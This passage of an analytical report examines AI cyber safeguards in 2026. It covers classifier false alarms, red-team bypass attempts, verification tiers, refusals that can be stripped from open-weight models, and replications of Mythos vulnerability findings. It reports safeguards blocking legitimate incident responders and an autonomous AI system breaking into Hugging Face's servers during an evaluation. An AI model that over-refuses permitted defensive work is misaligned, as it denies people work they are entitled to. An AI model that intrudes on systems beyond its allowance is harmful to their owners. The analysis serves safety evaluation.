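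The distinction between source and compiled code works best for commercial software whose source is secret. Attackers can read the source of open-source software, which includes all the OSS-Fuzz targets and many components of commercial products. For this software, Anthropic is relying on defenders to use the same findings faster than attackers do, and on its other blocks to keep Opus 5 from writing exploits.

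Those other blocks restrict a substantial ability. With safeguards off, Opus 5 completed about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, the model that answers blocked requests. The classifiers therefore withhold much more of Opus 5's exploit development than of its vulnerability discovery, most of which they are designed to allow. But they only cover use of Anthropic's models. Once Opus 5 has described a flaw, Anthropic cannot control whether the user fixes it or works on an exploit elsewhere.

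### False alarms on an engineering test

Frontier-Bench provides a rare published measure of how often the classifiers interfere with legitimate work. It has 74 difficult tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design, and Anthropic ran each one five times.

| Model | Calls flagged | Trials affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
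| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |

A call is a single exchange between the testing software and the model, and one trial can involve many. If the 42% is a share of all Fable 5's calls, as the wording suggests, the affected trials contained at least 1.6 times as many calls as the average trial. Long tasks may give the classifiers more chances to block a call. Suspicious material may also stay in the conversation record and cause repeated blocks.

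Nobody was attacking anything in these trials, so almost every intervention was presumably a false alarm. The share of affected trials fell by 85% between Fable 5 and Opus 5, which matches the 85% drop in interventions that Anthropic predicted for Opus 5's cyber classifiers. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the Frontier-Bench figures cover all the safety classifiers and some of the flags may have come from the biology ones. The tasks are harder and more technical than most customers' work, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

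False alarms also made Fable 5 appear worse at engineering. Anthropic gave the flagged calls to Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% on the whole benchmark. If the affected trials were no harder than the others and earned Opus 4.8's average score, Fable 5 would have scored roughly 39% without the interruptions. That is still below Opus 5, but it closes about half the gap. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Opus 5 is the better programmer.

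The figures don't measure how many attacks the classifiers stop, because the test contained no attacks. A filter that blocked calls at random could produce the same percentages. The figures also don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers are more precise than Anthropic's or just less strict.

In Anthropic's main internal test of its safeguards against attack, an automated attacker with no safeguards of its own can call the protected model up to 400 times to pursue a harmful goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Anthropic reports a very low success rate for both Fable 5 and Opus 5. It also hired outside testers to attack Opus 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, in a way that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from the security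 company Gray Swan made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none.

These results suggest that bypassing the classifiers takes considerable effort. But a determined group could spend far more than the 116 hours of human testing, and Anthropic chose both the testers and the tasks. The company expects people to find bypasses and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

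### Access for verified defenders

Verification programmes are meant to provide evidence of who is making a request and under what authority, which the request itself lacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which lifted the blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited uses such as ransomware. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* warned that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants and that approved users might still run into blocks.

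In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and extended it from Opus and Sonnet (its mid-priced line) to recent Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood at the start of December.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
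| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers have stricter requirements. Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. It must also run background checks and use devices it controls. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

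Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients. Those clients may receive finished reports or patches but may not prompt the models themselves. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or repurpose it.

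OpenAI's three-level scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is broadly similar to Anthropic's, but it gives specialists a separately trained model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around the same Claude models. According to the headline of a 30 April TechCrunch report, cited by the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its own Cyber model after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

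This arrangement gives the two companies considerable influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Vendors also seem to see access as an advantage. AppSec Santa lists an announcement in which IRONSCALES says it was the first email security vendor Anthropic had verified. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

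Approved users come much closer to a model's underlying capability, especially in the higher tiers. Public figures for Fable 5 or Opus 5 therefore understate what a verified penetration tester can get from Anthropic. The size of the gap is unknown because Anthropic has not published capability scores for each tier.

### Kimi K3 and downloaded weights

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with both "without pushback".

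This result probably describes K3 as Moonshot supplied it, before outsiders could remove its refusals. NIST, the US standards agency, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's files. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence that allows others to run the model on their own machines.

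Stronger refusals in K3 would have helped only until someone modified a downloaded copy. UK AISI points out that the developer can never withdraw a released model or improve the safeguards on copies already released. The institute also sees benefits in open release, because users get a model that no provider can change or retire, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

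K3's accessible capability was therefore about the same as its underlying capability from the start. That was tolerable partly because K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In later British testing, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, and the same argument about downloaded weights applies to it. Anthropic's classifiers can still stop people from using Claude for an attack, but they have less effect on what attackers can do overall once a comparable model is available without such classifiers.

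### The cost to defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the break-in happened during one of its own model evaluations. Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading commercial model to work out what the intruder had done. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the provider's classifiers blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

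The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The Stack reports that the team used the model to analyse more than 17,000 log entries left by the intruder.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked its team (Fortune, 2026), but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, Anthropic's safeguards failed by the company's own standard, because its published rules class log analysis and incident response as benign and describe any blocks on such work as likely false positives. Fable 5's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, but this fallback may not have helped. Opus 5 was not out yet, so the Opus model that blocked the team was an older one, possibly Opus 4.8 itself.

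Security professionals objected that the safeguards had restricted defenders instead of the attacker. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at Cequence Security, on the "asymmetry" between an attacking AI with no usage restrictions and defenders whose tools refused to help. The comparison is slightly unfair as a criticism of classifiers on public products, because the attacker was a developer's test system, not a criminal using a product with safeguards. Still, criminals can get a similar advantage by downloading an open-weight model. Hugging Face also downloaded one, but it lost time during an attack, and a less expert victim might not have managed it at all.

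The developers accept that false alarms are a real drawback. Anthropic defended Fable 5's wide safety margin by saying it allowed the company to offer the model's other abilities to everyone. Anthropic later sampled security-related conversations that a language model had judged purely defensive. It found that the classifiers on Opus 5, which came out about a week after the Hugging Face incident, blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's did.

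Anthropic has also tried to give defenders the model's results without giving them the model. Since August, its Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their tools, and is offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Code scanning suits an organisation that wants to find its own vulnerabilities before an attacker does. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which already had an intruder and needed to interpret a lot of unfamiliar evidence.

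Defense Access fits that situation better because it explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, but a two-day review is slow in an emergency, so organisations would have to enrol in advance. The tier is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier rules. In July the company classed reverse engineering malware as benign work that its classifiers were not meant to block. By October it was warning that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advising affected professionals to apply for verification.

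Verification also leaves the problem of confidentiality unsolved. A second benefit Hugging Face saw in running GLM 5.2 itself was that the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems. By default, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations keep that data in cloud storage they control, but this option was not yet generally available at the start of December.

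## Can other models find the same vulnerabilities?

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do with software flaws. Anthropic's rules for later models treat a search for vulnerabilities as less risky if other models could find the same ones. Within days of the April 2026 announcement, security companies began giving cheaper models the code in which Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. AISLE and Vidoc Security concluded that public models could match much of its work, while Semgrep concluded that they needed heavy hints to do so. The companies disagree mostly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

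### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, almost all without human help after the opening prompt. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so the researchers could describe only a few. These included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg and a critical flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. For some of the rest, they published hashes, short codes computed from documents, so they can later show that the documents existed in April.

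The separate claim about exploitation described a larger improvement over earlier models. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model already available to the public, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw on its own.

However, Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic had reported 112 bugs found by the model to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. Given Anthropic's own account of Opus 4.6, some successes are to be expected, and an older model finding a flaw that Mythos Preview found is evidence against only the discovery claim. AISLE asked models to outline an exploit but never ran the results, and the other replications did not try to build one.

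Anthropic's search method matters for judging whether the replications were fair. Each copy of Mythos Preview received a program's source code, a running version of the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model had already ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and Anthropic assigned the copies to different files, starting with the most promising. A copy could run the program to check suspected flaws, and another copy then filtered out trivial reports. On OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

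### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, described the company's test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published within two days of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE extracted the functions containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and gave them to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. For FreeBSD, AISLE explained how the function received its data. For OpenBSD, the prompt suggested considering the behaviour that caused the flaw.

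All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, AISLE graded the answers by how much of Anthropic's published explanation they recovered. The table also includes a later test in which AISLE gave the models the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had fixed the flaw.

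| Model | OpenBSD grade | Repaired FreeBSD code correctly judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

Even with the hint, only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier" and argues that no single model is best at security work. In a third test, which supports his argument, AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small open-weight models read it correctly, while many large commercial ones did not. However, AISLE first ran that test in May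 2025, and Opus 4.6 passes it.

Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they searched a full codebase without hints. The results show that recognising the FreeBSD flaw takes very little capability once someone has found the right function. They provide much less evidence about how hard it is to find that function.

### Why a model that flags everything proves nothing

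AISLE added the test on repaired code after Chase Brower, a reader, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Six models completed three runs on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18, as a critic pointed out in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*.

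Suppose two of a program's 1,000 functions contain a vulnerability. A model that answers "vulnerable" every time will find both, but it will also raise 998 false alarms, so the maintainer still won't know which two functions to fix. A model that catches every flaw but wrongly flags two-thirds of safe functions will raise about 665 false alarms. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that contains only flawed functions, as would a model that made no mistakes.

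The two-thirds rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. Repaired functions are unusually hard cases because they look almost identical to flawed ones, and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. But three clean runs are weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120b is reliable, because a model that raised a false alarm one time in five would pass all three about half the time.

The false-alarm rate of Mythos Preview is also unclear. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this does not show how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. The contractors saw only reports that had passed Anthropic's earlier checks.

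There is some evidence that Mythos Preview reports fewer false bugs than other models. Cloudflare, which tested it as a Project Glasswing partner, says that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, but calls Mythos Preview a clear improvement. Epoch AI attributes this partly to its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Maintainers can then spend less time on false reports.

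### Searching a whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, removed most of the help that AISLE had given models. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability in it. The models were Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each had eight attempts per flaw. To earn the top score, a model had to name the right function as its main finding and explain the flaw fully.

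No model earned that score in any of the 80 attempts. In 21 of them, the model mentioned the right function, but usually after reporting a different problem. Qwen mentioned it in all eight attempts on OpenBSD, and Opus 4.6 in seven of eight on FreeBSD. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, where in two attempts it named the right function first and explained part of the flaw. A patient reviewer might have found the flaw from some of these reports, but would have had to work through the wrong findings listed above it.

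Semgrep then gave the models only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts but left out the detail required for the top score. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave one full explanation and seven that were two-thirds complete, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. DeepSeek described the OpenBSD flaw correctly in one attempt but then concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep concluded that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". This is fair for the whole-file tests but harsh for the single-function tests, where the two strongest models understood most of what was wrong.

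Vidoc Security, another company with a product for finding and fixing flaws, got better results from two of the same models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. Vidoc told the model which file to examine. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate copy examined each section with access to the rest of the codebase. Vidoc made three attempts per flaw. It called a result "exact" if the model found the same underlying fault as Anthropic, and "partial" if the attempt was informative but fell short of that.

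Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the flaws in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library, exactly in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models got only partial results on FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The best wolfSSL attempt found the right place in the code but identified the wrong missing check and misjudged the consequences. Vidoc's title is therefore too broad, because only five of the ten combinations of model and product led to exact reproductions.

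Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's. Lenient grading cannot explain the difference, because the model named the wrong function in every Semgrep attempt. The most likely reason is the harness. Vidoc's made the model examine every part of the file closely, while Semgrep's let it settle on whatever seemed most suspicious.

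But splitting a file into sections also creates more chances for false alarms. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections, so if one in ten produced a false alarm, the real flaw would be listed with about four false ones. Vidoc does not give the number of false alarms in its runs, so its exact results could have come from short, accurate lists or from long ones that happened to include the real flaw.

### Nine flaws in "Will It Mythos?"

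A programmer who was sceptical of Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos built a larger test and published it as *Will It Mythos?* (2026) on the blog "I've done some things". It uses nine flaws that Anthropic credits Mythos with finding, each in the last version of the code before the fix. The models received the name of the affected file and could read the rest of the codebase, but had no hint about what was wrong.

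The best models found four of the nine vulnerabilities. These were GPT-5.5, the open-weight model MiMo, and a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had extra attempts because its software kept crashing. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four before its $100 budget ran out. The programmer had expected all the models to do better and conceded that the hardest flaws gave some support to the idea that Mythos is unusually good at this work.

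Several models could identify all nine flaws when pointed directly at them. The drop from nine to four without that hint is a good measure of how much the hint helps, although it may be too small, because the programmer excluded any flaw that an Opus model couldn't understand even when told where it was.

Each model normally had one run per flaw, so the exact ranking means little. A model with four successes and a model with three differ by a single flaw, which either might find or miss in another run. The programmer calls the data sparse and "not proof of anything".

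Safeguards also affected the results. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, refused to look for vulnerabilities in eight of the nine cases, so the programmer paid to use Google's models through the developer interface instead.

### Hints, hindsight and search budgets

The four studies set up their main tests as follows.

| Study | What the model had to search | Attempts per flaw | Evidence on false alarms |
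|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | One function, with hints | 1 | Later test on repaired code |
| Semgrep | One file, or one function | 8 | Records wrong main findings |
| Vidoc Security | One file, divided into sections | 3 | None published |
| *Will It Mythos?* | One file, with the codebase available | Usually 1 | Reports the share of findings that were correct |

Telling a model which file to examine gives it less of an advantage than it seems, because Anthropic also gave each copy of Mythos Preview a file to concentrate on, and security auditors normally review every file in turn. The more important difference is that Anthropic's copies covered many files, most of which presumably did not contain the famous flaw, while the replications used only files that did. A model that scores well on those files might still produce an unmanageable number of reports across a whole operating system.

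Tests like these also become much less informative once the answers are public. Carlini and colleagues used previously unknown flaws because a model tested on old ones may remember the solution. The April replications largely avoided this problem, since the flaws had only just become public and the models had almost certainly finished training. *Will It Mythos?* uses flaws that its creator believes became public after every model's training ended. The models it tested had internet access and could have looked up the answers, although there was no sign that they had. Repeating any of these experiments with a model trained in late 2026 would provide much weaker evidence, because explanations of the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws are now widely available.

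The replications also favour Mythos Preview through hindsight because they used only flaws it had already found. This gives it a perfect score by definition and leaves out everything it missed. Two equally good models would each find some flaws that the other didn't, so a test built from one model's successes would make the other look worse. Even a second run of the same model might not match the first. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings varied by as much as 30% between runs on the same code.

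The number of attempts matters just as much. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time, but in 50 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Opus 4.6's eight failures on the OpenBSD file in Semgrep's test don't prove that the model couldn't find the flaw with more attempts. Anthropic reports a thousand runs on OpenBSD but not how many covered that file, so Mythos Preview's success rate per attempt is unknown.

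Spending also makes the real-world evidence harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April 2026, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners, but Anthropic had also offered those partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities if anyone had spent as much on running them.

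### AISLE's argument that the system matters more

AISLE responds to the criticism about hints by arguing that a good security system provides them automatically. Software around the model can divide the code into small pieces, add relevant background and check the results, so the model never has to process the whole codebase at once. In AISLE's view, a cheap model that examines all the code can make up for being worse at spotting vulnerabilities than an expensive model that examines only the most promising parts.

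AISLE tested a simple scanner that uses a cheap model to summarise each file, look for flaws and then review its own reports several times. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that six models, given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time in the first test, raised none in three runs, though it missed the real flaw once. The results support AISLE's claim that better checking can compensate for a weak model, at least on this flaw, but they exclude false alarms about other parts of the file.

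AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. After the scanner reviewed its own findings, hundreds remained, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. The whole exercise, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost less than $100 in model fees.

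Those discoveries are better evidence than the repeat of Anthropic's result because nobody knew beforehand that the bugs existed. But the model fees exclude the cost of review, and nobody knows how many of the hundreds of unexamined findings were wrong. AISLE also designed the scanner after the FreeBSD flaw became public and tuned its prompts to that general class of error. Fort does not report rediscovering the harder OpenBSD flaw.

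An outside researcher, clearbluejar, got a less clear result with the same scanner. *System Over Model, Tested* describes running it with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the critical flaw. Both models missed the flaw on the first run. GPT-OSS-20b produced 21 findings, and Gemma 4 31B produced 30, one of which was a real but different defect.

The misses were partly due to chance. When clearbluejar ran Gemma on the vulnerable file another 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the scanner's review in 11 of 14 further attempts. The false alarms were harder to eliminate. An extra filtering step cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to five and kept the critical flaw when clearbluejar supplied it separately, but a person still had to check the five. This supports AISLE's view that much of the result depends on the system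 around the model, but it also supports the critics, because AISLE's published system was not good enough to make these models' reports usable.

Semgrep's *Mythos* objects more broadly that finding a known flaw after the fact means little unless the tester also reports false alarms and shows that the method works elsewhere. It adds that Mythos Preview's biggest advance is in writing exploits. Fort largely accepts this, but replies that defenders need reliable discovery and repair much more often than they need complete exploits. That is a reasonable argument about what defenders should buy, but it is less relevant to whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model, since a restriction is meant to hinder attackers, who do need exploits.

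Each company's conclusion suits its business. AISLE and Vidoc sell systems built around models, so they benefit if customers believe that any good model will do. Semgrep reported that models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious code, a result it admitted was "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Anthropic sells access to models, and clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems. These interests are a reason to check the results. AISLE, Semgrep and clearbluejar make this easier by publishing detailed outputs or test files.

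### Tests that included Mythos

None of the replications ran Mythos Preview alongside the other models. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* later included Mythos in a comparison on one class of web flaw, which lets one user reach another user's data. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 model configurations by the share of known flaws found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run beat it on both that measure and accuracy.

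The result should not be taken as a general ranking. Semgrep graded Mythos with a language model and the others with fixed rules. Mythos was also running inside Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, so it may have searched less thoroughly for the one being scored. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that skill at finding memory errors in operating systems carries over to every other kind of vulnerability.

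The best-known independent trial is on curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the first scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He never got direct access to the model, so someone who had access ran the scan and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The report also listed about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and very few of these were false alarms.

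Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already scanned curl, which led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that there were easier bugs to find when those tools ran, and that Mythos might do better on other software. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had already found everything Mythos would have found.

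That may be right, but many flaws remained that neither Mythos nor the earlier tools had reported. In June, the curl project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One had been in the code for 25 years. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) credits six of curl's vulnerabilities that year to AISLE. So the short list from Mythos was poor evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws.

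In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was also empty. AISLE then scanned the code and submitted 29 reports, and curl's security team soon accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-nil win over the leading AI companies. The comparison is unusually clean in one respect, because Stenberg published the empty results before AISLE ran its scan, and curl's own team judged the reports.

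AISLE's result is much less informative about models. Fort does not name the models AISLE used, and he had said in April that the company's system draws on several developers' models, including Anthropic's. AISLE also knew the code well, since it counts the curl project among its product's users. The result shows that AISLE's system found flaws that a Mythos scan had missed, but not that another model is better than Mythos, or even that AISLE used a different one.

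In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 more flaws, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. He did not say who had found the high-severity flaw or whether they had used AI. The announcement gives no dates for when the flaws entered the code, but they were probably not all added after the August scans that found nothing.

Anthropic itself found more vulnerabilities in curl in November. Its OSS-Scanner service, which checks important open-source projects for free, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not disclose which model the service uses. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

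Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine fault, but only five (11%) described vulnerabilities by the curl team's standards. The team had recently raised those standards, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but thought they labeled far too many bugs as security problems. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

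## Comparing models on shared cyber tests

The replications of Mythos Preview's discoveries left out Mythos Preview, so they could not measure how far ahead of other models it was. Shared tests can measure this because the testers give every model the same tasks and grade the results the same way. In 2026, government institutes, universities and Epoch AI published such comparisons, which cover exploit writing and attacks on networks much better than vulnerability discovery. Mythos Preview had a large lead in exploit writing when Anthropic announced it, but the lead lasted about five months at most.

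### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the British tests

The UK's AISI tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

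The early checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and had little chance to try.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that a newer checkpoint did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

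GPT-5.5's result tied the first Mythos Preview result at three completions each. On 13 May the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the institute had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Epoch AI attributes claims like this partly to there being two Mythos Preview checkpoints. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the stronger one.

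Schneier's headline also went beyond what the institute had tested. The institute's tasks and ranges contain weaknesses planted by the designers, which a model has to find and exploit. They don't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also given the institute a checkpoint with reduced refusals, so people using the generally available GPT-5.5 did not necessarily have access to the ability that the institute measured.

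Some of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. AISI summarises performance on its smaller tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February the institute estimated that the best models' horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. One model may still be much better than the other, but AISI would need harder tasks to find out.

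### What ten attempts can establish

If a model finishes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 60% (the 95% Wilson interval). For 6 of 10, the interval is 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap, so the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint might have been no better than GPT-5.5 at finishing The Last Ones. If two models both had a true success rate of 45% and made ten attempts each, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

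A tester would need about 40 attempts with each model to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one fairly reliably. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 30 extra attempts would cost about $2,600. A stronger model may cost more, and a single run can take many hours.

The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attacks, because each attempt yields a count from 0 to 32 instead of a pass or fail. But steps vary in difficulty, and two models with the same average may have stalled at the same obstacle for different reasons. AISI notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

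The results on The Last Ones therefore aren't enough to show that Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, are some evidence of a lead, but 3 in 10 against 0 in 10 is also weak by itself. Exploit writing provides much better evidence.

### Exploit writing in May 2026

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on the same 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model had three attempts per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. For five of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each stage in at least one attempt.

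| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
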